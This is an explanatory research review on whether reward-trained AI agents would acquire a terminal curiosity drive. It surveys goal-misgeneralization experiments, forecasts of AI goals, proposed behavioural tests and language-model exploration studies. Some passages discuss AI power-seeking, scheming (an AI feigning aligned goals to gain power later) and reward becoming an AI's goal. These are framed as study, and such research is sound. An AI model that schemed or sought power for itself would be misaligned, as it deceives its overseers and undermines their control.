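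Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made a parallel argument about power in 2024. He argued that people will train AIs to complete tasks reliably, that many tasks involve seeking power, and that training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking actions. He sees a decent chance that the strengthened circuits will prioritize gaining power for the AI itself, not just for the user. Replacing "power" with "information" gives something very close to Ngo's premises. Power and information also overlap, because information is itself a way to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out.

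Gwern Branwen replied to Turner that this "intrinsic" drive looked the same as an ordinary instrumental one. An agent that buys a little spare computing power without knowing how it will use it is being prudent, like someone who buys insurance. Agents also can't deliberate about everything. People don't weigh up the reasons for each muscle contraction, but their movements still serve their purposes. Branwen's reply works well against Turner's predictions that AIs will be easy to steer towards power and will seek it in new settings without any larger plan, since a flexible agent might do both without valuing power as an end. The reply is weaker if an agent gives up reward to get something it knows can't help it.

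### Which goal wins when several fit?

The closest experiments involve objects and places rather than knowledge. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, in which an agent rewarded for opening chests kept collecting keys it no longer needed. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen.

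Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because collecting them gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. Novelty has the same advantage, since an agent can meet many new things before it completes a single task.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent trained in Monster Gridworld, a game where it scored points for apples and needed shields against five monsters that chased it. Training episodes were short, and the monsters were a threat for most of each one. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, when it no longer needed them to survive.

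In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin on 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it on 55.50 per cent, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

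They also developed a method that used the training record and unrewarded images of new levels to generate two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, further training raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard to build on, but the result illustrates that the original rewards were consistent with both goals.

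CoinRun also shows how hard it can be to tell which goal a network has learned. One part of Langosco and colleagues' agent estimated how much reward would follow, and another part chose the actions. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Similarly, a curious agent might assign a high value to unfamiliar places without going to them, or go to them without assigning them a high value.

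When two visible features predict reward equally well, which one an agent learns to pursue seems to vary with the set-up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour, and learned to value the cross shape most easily and the colour black least easily. Assuming that networks prefer simple goals isn't enough to predict these results, so it is also a poor guide to where novelty would rank.

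The order of training also matters. In Brown and Young's experiments, if an agent's second goal had the same shape or colour as its first, the agent came to value that shared feature more strongly, and it valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. If this applies to curiosity, an agent trained from scratch that liked novelty early on might be slower to learn the intended goal. But a language model that had already learned to do what users want might develop little liking for novelty, because pursuing its existing goal would earn it most of the reward.

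### What varied training removes and what it leaves

Designers can sometimes break an accidental link with little effort. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it. The link was harder to break in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

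Training on many kinds of task breaks such links on a larger scale. This removes many of the proxies that would compete with curiosity but, as Ngo argued, leaves those that are useful almost everywhere. For example, finding out where the coin is helps an agent wherever the designers put it.

The intended goal is also a candidate, since it matches the reward on every task if the designers have chosen the reward well. Exploring matches the reward only when there is something useful to learn. Designers can include tasks on which exploring wastes reward, but these may have little effect on training. An agent that runs right in CoinRun can lose the entire reward for a level, whereas a pointless look around may waste only a step or two. If looking around reduces the reward by 0.02 on one task in a hundred, the average loss is 0.0002 per task.

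Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that try to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, on the tasks where it is greatest instead of on average. A loss of 0.02 then counts in full even if the task is rare. The team proved that an idealised version is robust against goal misgeneralisation, and found that practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed. A weak liking for novelty might still survive a practical version, since even its worst shortfall would be small.

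### How curiosity compares with rival predictions

Kokotajlo wrote *AI Goals Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In April 2025, he and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI that could do all the work of a human research engineer. An AI could have several of these goals, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

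| Goal | Kokotajlo | Second forecaster | Third forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo lists a "curiosity drive" in the fifth row, along with a drive to accumulate resources and an aversion to sameness, like boredom. The row also includes proxies that are useful only in training. For example, an AI trained on computer games might want to increase any score it saw, and get distracted by a score counter added to its office chat program. The figures of 50 to 80 per cent cover all of these, so the probability for curiosity alone could be much lower. Kokotajlo's own argument against convergent goals is that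 they are rather specific compared with all the other possible proxies.

Another objection is that following the specification or the developers' intentions would also earn high reward, so training might produce one of those goals instead. This objection is serious if the AI already understands the specification. The usual answer is that the rewards sometimes conflict with the specification. For example, raters may reward an answer that only appears honest. Such conflicts push the AI away from the specified goal, but they push it towards curiosity only if the extra reward comes from exploring.

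The argument for reward itself becoming the goal is that any other goal will sometimes lower the AI's score in training, and each time it does, training will adjust the AI to care more about its score. This would gradually weaken a liking for novelty too. Kokotajlo replies that such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and that few people become obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. The forecasters' estimates on this question ranged from 5 to 50 per cent.

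The forecasters also gave an 80 to 90 per cent chance that an AI would pursue one goal under certain conditions and a different goal otherwise. Such an AI, if curious, might follow instructions whenever they were clear and seek novelty only when it had a free choice. It would lose almost no reward in training, so it is a more plausible outcome than an AI that weighs novelty against every task.

### Can simplicity or counting predict an AI's goals?

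Much of the dispute about predicting goals concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its designers' goals so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming in the report *Scheming AIs*. An AI with almost any long-term goal could earn high reward by scheming, whereas an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do so. According to this argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because there are more ways to be one.

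Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and could then add numbers it hadn't seen. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to other sums, so someone counting functions would have predicted that the network would fail.

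Steven Byrnes answered in a comment that a proper counting argument is the same as a simplicity argument. Suppose ten yes-or-no settings determine what a program does. A rule that depends on four of them leaves six free, so 2⁶ = 64 combinations produce it. A rule that depends on seven leaves three free, so only 2³ = 8 combinations produce it. If we count combinations of settings instead of functions, the first rule, which is three bits shorter, is eight times as common. By this count, we should expect networks to often learn the short rule for addition, and they do.

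Ngo's argument about curiosity relies on exploring being useful on many tasks, not on the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes counting arguments as applying when we have no strong reason to expect a particular outcome, and Ngo offers such a reason. Two other objections from Belrose and Pope are more relevant. They argue that "simple" often has no clear meaning, and that if it just means "likely to result from training", calling a goal simple explains nothing. Carlsmith also finds discussions of simplicity often "problematically vague".

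They also object that a network may not have a separate part that holds its goal. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to suggest several plans for an operation and a second program to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered vastly more plans, they would expect it to choose odd ones, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits. Similarly, a network might use a novelty score to choose between its options without the whole agent becoming a determined seeker of knowledge. This weakens the argument that an easily computed signal would become a terminal goal, but doesn't rule it out, since planning agents can be built, or can learn, to pursue whatever their scores measure.

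Commenters on the essay also disagreed about CoinRun. One argued that the network learned to go for the coin when coins were placed randomly, even though many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Another answered that simple, well-fitting rules with unwanted results vastly outnumber those with the results people want. The first replied that this argument would also apply to image classifiers and language-model assistants, which often generalise as intended.

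Researchers could make the dispute about curiosity less vague by measuring the description lengths of different rules for exploring. Marty and colleagues measured a rule's description length by how quickly a network learned it. Researchers could similarly train copies of one network to choose by novelty, by the value of information or by what a user wants, and compare how many examples each copy needed. They would have to run the test on both a pretrained language model and a network with random starting weights, because the easiest rule to learn may differ between them.

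## What do tests on trained agents and language models show?

An agent that likes novelty and an agent that calculates the value of information can behave identically as long as exploring is worthwhile. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* illustrates this with a simulated agent that chooses repeatedly between two options. The left option never gives a reward, and the right one gives a reward half the time. An agent that wants only reward comes to prefer the right option, and so does an agent that wants only information, because the results there are harder to predict. An experimenter can tell the two motives apart only by making the more informative option the less rewarding one.

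### Making curiosity expensive

The two levers from the earlier example provide such a test when only one pull is left. The known lever gives a reward of 0.5, and the untried one gives 0.4 on average. Nothing the agent learns from this pull can help it later, so an agent that values only reward takes the known lever. An agent that values novelty at more than 0.1 takes the untried one. The experimenter can also measure the drive's strength by raising the known lever's reward until the agent switches to it. If the agent switches at 0.55, it values novelty at 0.15.

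An agent might try the untried lever for reasons other than curiosity. It may not recognise that the game is ending. If it expects one more pull with probability p, trying the new lever is worth 0.4 + 0.7p and staying with the known one is worth 0.5 + 0.5p, so it should explore whenever p is above one half. It may also be choosing partly at random. To check, the experimenter can let it learn beforehand that one lever yields 0.5 and the other 0.4. If it still picks the worse lever just as often, novelty isn't the reason. Or it may have a habit of trying everything once, because that worked in thousands of training games. A large enough reward from the known lever should override a drive for novelty but not this habit.

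Psychologists use a similar test on people. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, in which players choose between two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters choose the first four plays so that, in one condition, the player sees one machine pay out once and the other three times. The player then gets either one free choice or six. If players pick the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices, the difference reflects how useful the information could be later. If players also prefer it when they know they have only one choice, later use can't explain that preference.

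Three other tests work on the same principle.

| Test | What a calculator does | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the agent information that can't affect its reward | Refuses to pay | The agent thinks the information is useful, or enjoys good news |
| Put a source of random noise beside the task | Ignores it once it knows the noise is random | The agent still expects to find a pattern |
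| Let the agent continue once it knows all it needs | Stops exploring | Habit, or doubt about whether it has finished |

A negative result on the noise test is evidence against a drive for surprise but not against one for information gain. Gruaz and colleagues note that different experiments on people have pointed to novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment as the motive. They suggest using their maze-generating program to find layouts where agents with different drives would behave as differently as possible.

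Neural networks can also fail to act on information they contain. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports tests of three language models on a grid world and a simulated shopping site. The researchers could read from the models' internal activity which actions would lead to better results, yet the models didn't reliably choose those actions. An agent could therefore estimate correctly that the untried lever is worse and pull it anyway. A novelty signal inside a network also isn't enough to establish a drive, since the signal may have no effect on what the agent does.

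### What people and monkeys will pay to know

People and monkeys will give up some reward for information they can't use. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 565 people a series of choices between two gambles. Four stacks of coins showed each gamble's possible payouts, at a cent per coin. A colour showed whether the player would find out the result of that round. The instructions made clear that finding out would change nothing, because the player had no further decision to make.

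People chose the informative gamble 69 per cent of the time. On average, they would give up 1 cent for the information, or 17 per cent of a typical gamble's payout. Four monkeys did a similar task for juice, and one of them would give up 16 per cent of its average reward for the information. The monkeys always saw the amount shortly before the juice arrived, whichever gamble they had chosen, so they didn't need the earlier information to get ready to drink.

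The researchers reversed the meaning of the colours halfway through each person's session, so a liking for one colour couldn't explain the result. They also used a questionnaire to check whether people had mistaken the informative colour for a sign of higher pay. People who understood the colours still valued information more when the outcome was less certain.

People gave up an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain results, but they also gave up 0.72 cents when the result was already certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some wanted confirmation that the money was coming. The difference of 0.34 cents is therefore a safer estimate of what people would pay to resolve uncertainty. A test on an AI agent needs the same control, in which the agent is offered information it already has.

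The team also recorded neurons in the monkeys' lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily old part of the brain. Many of these neurons tracked the combined value of juice and information, and applying a weak electric current there shifted the monkeys' choices. This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone because it connects the monkeys' liking for information to the signal that guides their decisions.

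This evidence still concerns one kind of information. *A neural network for information seeking*, which reports related work on monkeys, cautions that the brain network it identifies motivates them to find out whether a reward is coming, but may not motivate them to seek other knowledge. People might also want to know a gamble's result because they enjoy looking forward to a win. *Curiosity or savouring?* tested this with lotteries that could bring gains or losses and whose outcomes players could not influence. Players' wish to know depended both on how uncertain the result was and on whether they stood to gain or lose.

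The secret of a magic trick brings no money, so it avoids this problem. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people films of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about each one. The participants then saw a wheel of fortune with between a 16.7 and an 83.3 per cent chance of winning. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret after the experiment, but if they lost, they expected an electric shock. They had already felt a sample shock and wore the electrodes throughout.

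When the chance of winning was the same, people gambled more often if they were more curious. In the researchers' statistical model, a one-unit rise in curiosity multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2. The participants had gone without food, and a one-unit rise in how much they wanted a pictured snack multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.1. Curiosity also predicted gambling among another 61 people tested in a brain scanner, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks.

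To test whether curiosity had merely made people too optimistic, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before each decision. Curiosity again predicted who would gamble, but it didn't predict the estimates. The data favoured a model of the estimates that left out curiosity over one that included it by about 175 to 1. An experiment on an AI agent could use the same check by asking the agent to estimate how many pulls are left, or by reading the estimate from its network.

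### What agents trained only on reward compute

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) gives the closest look at agents trained only on task reward. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the true probabilities of the tasks it may face, updates them correctly after each observation, and maximizes expected reward over the whole task. It values information only for its effect on reward, so it is the pure calculator from the lever example.

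Mikulik and colleagues trained small networks with a memory on 14 types of task, ten networks per type. The tasks were simple enough to work out the optimal behaviour exactly. In ten of them, the network had to predict what would come next, such as the next toss of a biased coin. In the other four, it had to choose between two levers with unknown payoffs, 20 times per game. The networks behaved differently early in training, but by the end they were all almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent.

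Mikulik and colleagues then compared what the agents kept in memory. When each lever either wins or loses, the optimal agent only needs to remember how often each one has done so. They trained a separate network to translate the first network's memory into this tally, and had the optimal agent choose levers based on the translation. It earned almost the same reward. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details such as the order of the results.

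These findings favour calculation as the explanation for why the networks try unfamiliar levers. If a network keeps an accurate tally and acts on it almost perfectly, we don't need to assume a separate liking for novelty. All ten networks learned this solution, so it wasn't an accident of one training run.

They don't rule out a weak drive, however. On the lever tasks, the researchers counted a difference from the optimal agent only if it affected reward. A network that chose the less familiar lever whenever the expected payoffs were within 0.01 of each other would lose at most 0.01 on any such pull, which would barely show in the average. The evidence from memory is also weaker for levers than for predictions. The lever networks' memories often matched the optimal agent's about as well before training as after. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random network stores nearly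 every history differently, which makes translation easy.

The comparison with the optimal agent also does not amount to a last-pull test. That agent chose levers by their Gittins index, a score that combines a lever's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it. The standard index is calculated for play that never ends, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per pull. In the two-lever example, trying the new lever would then be worth (0.4 + 0.3γ)/(1 − γ), against 0.5/(1 − γ) for the known one. An agent using this index would try the new lever whenever γ was above one third, even on the last pull. It would appear to have a curiosity drive, but only because it had calculated as if play would continue.

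Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks that can represent the optimal policy and whose training reaches it. Training doesn't always reach it. Norman and Clune's agents settled on the safe lever and stopped exploring, while Rentschler and Roberts's agent kept exploring even when training gave it no credit for later rewards. Neither is a clear case of a drive, since the first agents explored too little and the second may have explored because its estimates were noisy.

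Standard meta-training produces agents that are neutral about ambiguity, meaning that they don't treat a choice differently just because they know little about it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a modified training procedure that produces agents that do. So a network can learn an attitude towards the unknown itself, but in this case it took a deliberate change to the training. The method could help check curiosity tests, because it might supply agents that researchers know to be attracted to the unfamiliar.

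### Levers and potions for language models

Language models are harder to interpret than Mikulik's networks because they learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gave language models and people the same lever tasks and distinguished directed exploration (choosing an option because one knows little about it) from random exploration (choosing less consistently). Without written reasoning, the models showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. With four levers, they explored more than people at the start and less towards the end.

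A curiosity drive should produce directed exploration that continues to the last pull. The models' exploration declined, which is closer to the behavior of an agent that explores only when it calculates that the information will be useful. But an agent that chose at random until it was sure of the best lever would also show a decline. Letting the models reason before choosing made their exploration more directed. With reasoning, some of them, especially Gemini, behaved much like people when rewards were stable, but they showed almost no directed exploration when rewards drifted.

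Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that today's language-model agents don't explore curiously. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so in their view the agent varies its actions without improving its understanding of the environment. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, chooses actions for what it can learn from them, and retains what it learns after the text is no longer in its context. A curious agent studying a new material, for example, would compare several hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguishes them, instead of testing ideas in arbitrary order.

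Fixed weights alone don't prove the point made by Amayuelas and colleagues, because Mikulik's networks had fixed weights during each game and still kept an accurate tally in memory. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a language model can do something similar with the text it has read. If a system's workings are hidden, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it. Their definition is also stricter in one respect than the one in the alignment argument. An agent that gave up reward to see new things, and forgot them the next day, would fail their test but still have a terminal goal of novelty.

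Letting models choose what to learn is a better test of their motives. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game about brewing six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 rounds, the player chose a potion, guessed its recipe and learned whether the guess was right. The 175 human players got nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know that a test would follow, but they tended to work through the potions and rehearse the recipes they had found. On the test, they were right 64 per cent of the time.

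GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions more successfully than people during the game but did worse on the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. This is evidence against a drive for knowledge in those models, because repeating a known recipe teaches nothing, and trying another potion would have meant giving up only a "correct" message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

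Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly all the recipes and cycled through the potions as people did. A curious agent would do this, but so would a model that expected a test or imitated a conscientious student. Asking GPT-5 and Qwen to reason step by step partly closed the gap between their game and test scores, so some of their repetition may have come from not thinking ahead rather than from a settled preference for success over learning.

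Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 20 scenarios to test whether language models value some situations as means to others. In one scenario, one starting situation has a 70 per cent chance of a good ending and the other has a 20 per cent chance. If a model's preferences between starting situations follow from how it values the endings, it is treating the starting situations as means. More capable models fitted this pattern better. A version for curiosity could add a starting situation in which the model learns something that can't affect the ending, and check whether the model rates it more highly. This would still test only answers about imaginary situations, and a model may not act as it answers.

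### What models do without a task

If a model had a curiosity drive, it might show most clearly when the model had no assigned task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task; one version was just "Do what you want." In another 600 runs, the prompt was to write a short summary of the files. Each run could last up to 50 turns.

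Exploration took up 84.1 per cent of all turns, but not all of it looked like curiosity. The models spent 27.3 per cent of all turns rereading files and only 7.9 per cent reading a record for the first time. The files never changed unless the model changed them, so rereading offered nothing new. There were only about ten records, so the models could soon run out of new ones, but they were free to stop. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a summary and finished. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns and ended by rereading the first file it had opened.

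These models kept exploring after it stopped being useful, so on a simple count they would pass the third test in the table. Their behavior fits a habit better than a drive. In about a third of the runs without a task, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. Kozachek and Srivastava's software gave it no way to ask a user for one, so it may have kept opening files because it had no other way to proceed.

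When asked to summarise the files, the models read the records in only half of the runs, compared with 97 per cent when they had no task. Opening a few more files would have taken little extra work and improved the summary. A model that valued new information for its own sake would have had that reason to read the records as well as the summary. However, the panel consisted mostly of small or older models, and the results differed greatly between models.

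In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) observed more purposeful behaviour in six larger models. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory store and a way to message an operator. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run. One o3 agent set out to build a knowledge base, drew on its own memory to study how ants find food, and invented an algorithm in which ants also leave a warning scent. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical inquiry into its own nature in all three runs. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle, then set about improving the experiment.

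This looks much more like human curiosity than rereading a file does. But Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploring was in effect its task. The agent also gave up nothing by exploring. The study shows what these models do when invited to explore freely, and the consistency within some models suggests that their training strongly influences what they do. Szeider thinks the behaviour probably reflects human-written training text and not self-awareness.

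### Three sources of apparent curiosity

A language model might appear curious because it learned from curious people, because its developers trained it to be, or because exploring earned it reward on many tasks. Only the last explanation would support Ngo's argument.

The way language models ask questions shows the influence of human text. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) compared models with people from different countries and found that the models expressed curiosity most like people in Western countries. We would expect this pattern if models had picked up curiosity from the writing that dominates their training data, and would have less reason to expect it if the drive had arisen because exploring helped on tasks. The researchers also made models express more curiosity by training them further on suitable examples.

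Developers also try to make models curious on purpose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists curiosity among the traits the company wants them to have. If Claude asks an eager question about a user's hobby, it may be doing what its developers intended. That curiosity might still be a terminal goal, but one the developers chose rather than a side effect of task reward.

Even without such a plan, training could reward curious-sounding questions because users like them. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) separates questions that invite reflection or further exploration from those that only clarify a request or keep the conversation going. Users tended to engage more deeply and show more curiosity themselves after a model asked a question of the first type. A model trained on signs of engagement could learn to ask such questions even if it had no use for the answers.

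Developers' own assessments of their models don't separate these sources either. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's safety and behaviour, Anthropic found that the model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks when it could choose between tasks. A model that chose an interesting puzzle over a dull one might be expressing the character it was given. To show a drive for knowledge, it would have to choose the puzzle even when this meant giving up something else it was trying to achieve.

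No published study appears to isolate the third source, reward across many tasks. The nearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning and found that training on tasks made them explore less. But the researchers had told the models to explore, so the result concerns how well they followed that instruction as much as any drive to explore. The information the models gathered was also of little use, since exploring before a task slightly lowered the task-trained models' average success rates, by 0.4 points for one and about 1 point for the other.

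Several groups have taught language models to explore more by rewarding success over repeated attempts. They measured how often the models succeeded and how many new places they visited, but these measures can't distinguish a drive to seek information for its own sake from a better calculation of when exploring is useful. None of the groups tested whether the trained model would give up more reward than the original model for information it couldn't use.

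## Would the drive survive as the agent became more capable?

An agent that has acquired a curiosity drive may later lose it. Developers usually keep training a successful agent, on harder tasks or with stricter rewards. The drive sometimes changes what the agent does in ways that lower its reward, and further training can weaken the drive only in those situations. A capable agent may also examine its own motives and decide that it would be better off without this one. In doing so it can consider situations it has never met, but it judges them by the goals it already has.

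### When would further training remove it?

The two-lever example shows how weak the pressure from training against the drive can be. Suppose the agent plays in blocks, with a new untried lever in each. In a block of one pull, an agent that tries the new lever out of curiosity earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. If one block in a hundred has only one pull, this lowers the average reward by 0.001 per block. In the other 99, trying the lever is the right choice, and in a block of ten pulls it adds 1.7 on average. If the network responds to all blocks alike, training therefore pushes it strongly towards exploring. Training can correct the mistake in one-pull blocks only if the network can tell short blocks from long ones.

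Even then, the correction is slow if the agent has a firm habit. Let p be the probability that it explores in a one-pull block, and suppose that a single adjustable number z controls p through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average policy-gradient push on z is then proportional to

−0.01 · 0.1 · p(1 − p).

This is −0.00025 when p is 0.5, but only about −0.00001 when p is 0.99. An agent that nearly always explores rarely takes the known lever, so training provides few comparisons between the two.

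A weak signal can still accumulate over many tries. The untried lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0, so an average loss of 0.1 is hard to detect at first. After about 96 tries, the loss is twice the standard error, which is the typical error in an average of that many results. Reaching 96 tries takes about 9,600 blocks if one block in a hundred is short, and many training runs are far longer than that, but it takes nearly ten million blocks if only one in 100,000 is short.

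Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common such revealing situations have to be. They varied the share of levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal led to different behaviour, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in a game with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this, and training for much longer helped only slightly. An agent usually loses less reward by being curious than by going to the wrong place, so a curiosity drive might survive even when revealing situations are more common than in these experiments.

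The same researchers also tested methods that replay the levels on which the agent falls furthest short. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced the right goal when just 1 per cent of levels were revealing. But they can fail to remove a curiosity drive if they also control information hidden from the agent. Suppose the method can choose whether the untried lever is good. If it is good, an agent that plays safe on a single pull falls 0.5 short. If it is worthless, an agent that explores falls 0.5 short. The policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall therefore explores half the time, even though exploring loses 0.1 on average. To train the drive away, designers would have to let the method choose the length of each block but leave the quality of the lever to chance.

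### Longer tasks and wasted steps

Distraction can do much more harm on long tasks. Suppose each needless detour carries a 1 per cent chance that a coding agent loses track of its task and fails. Its chance of success would be 98 per cent with two detours but only 13 per cent with two hundred. Training that rewards success would then select strongly against the drive.

But long tasks also contain more that is worth finding out. And if the only reward comes after thousands of actions, the training algorithm has trouble identifying which detours reduced it. The agent might learn only to postpone indulging its curiosity until it has finished the task, which would barely reduce its reward.

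Developers can also penalize the agent for each step it takes. At 0.01 per step, a pointless ten-step look around reduces its reward by 0.1, as much as picking the wrong lever. The penalty is the same for useful exploration, so it favors an agent that can judge when looking is worthwhile. It has no effect on a preference that takes no extra steps, such as choosing the less familiar of two equally good routes.

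### Do goals learned early last?

Ngo suggested in a footnote that goals learned early may stay strong. Brown and Young's retrained maze agents offer a direct test of this. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds after retraining. Across all the agents trained in two stages, features found only in the first goal ended up with a much higher value than in otherwise similar agents that had never pursued those features.

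The mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so an agent that still liked blue diamonds had nothing to make a detour for. The old preferences therefore survived without being tested against the 0.1 penalty these agents received for each step that didn't reach the goal.

Brown and Young's mathematical model makes this explicit. It gives each object a value v, and the agent goes for a lone object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on a goal raises its value towards a fixed level, about 1.4 in their fit, and then stops. If the network treats an older goal as unrelated, the older goal's value doesn't move. If the older object is also in the maze, the formula gains a term that pushes its value down, in proportion to

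P(agent picks the goal) · P(agent picks the older object).

The push is therefore weak if the agent almost always ignores the older object or almost always chases it. By analogy, a curiosity drive would survive any training that offered no useless novelty to chase.

In these results, however, what an agent learned earlier strongly affected its preferences, while the order of learning mattered much less. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. A version that left out the order of the two stages was correct in 87.1 per cent, and one that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3 per cent. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and they note that far longer training might reduce the influence of earlier goals.

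Language models show a similar pattern in the opinions they express. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through two stages of training. The models first learned to imitate sample answers, then learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one of the Llama models, the first stage raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9 per cent of the training steps. The second stage usually changed the models' opinions much less.

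Bhatia and colleagues trace this to the training data. The better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions, so training on them does little to change the model's own. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, the second stage did change the models' opinions, and how much depended on the training algorithm. An opinion in a chatbot's answer is very different from a goal that guides action. Still, the finding fits the lever calculation, in which a preference persists because later training rarely penalizes it.

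An early habit may also last because developers keep using the old training material. In an experiment in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks first learned restraint from humans, until they broke a rule less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Then they trained in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. By the end, a network that kept rehearsing its earlier experience broke the rule about 12 per cent of the time, while networks that didn't rehearse broke it at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

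Rehearsal preserved bad habits too. A network that first trained for 2,000 rounds in the sandbox still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning from humans. If curiosity behaves like these habits, it could last as long as training still includes tasks that reward exploring, and fade quickly if developers switched to tasks where exploring only lost reward.

### Could a capable agent do without curiosity?

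An agent would have reason to keep its curiosity if losing it would make the agent less capable. In an online debate about the kinds of mind that machine learning is likely to produce, one commenter argued that a curiosity drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning, but that developers could plausibly switch it off without reducing the AI's abilities once the AI was intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking. Even without curiosity, an AI trying to rescue someone from a burning house would look for every possible way in because it wanted the person to live. People likewise read very boring books when they need the information in them.

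A second commenter objected that circumstances keep changing, so an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice that the floor was getting hot. The first commenter replied that losing the queen in chess is usually a disaster, yet the chess program AlphaZero plays well without a built-in urge to protect it, because it can learn when the queen matters. The commenter argued that if people can see that an AI is failing to notice things, a sufficiently intelligent AI can see it too and correct the fault. The second commenter found this helpful but still thought researchers needed to understand how curiosity works.

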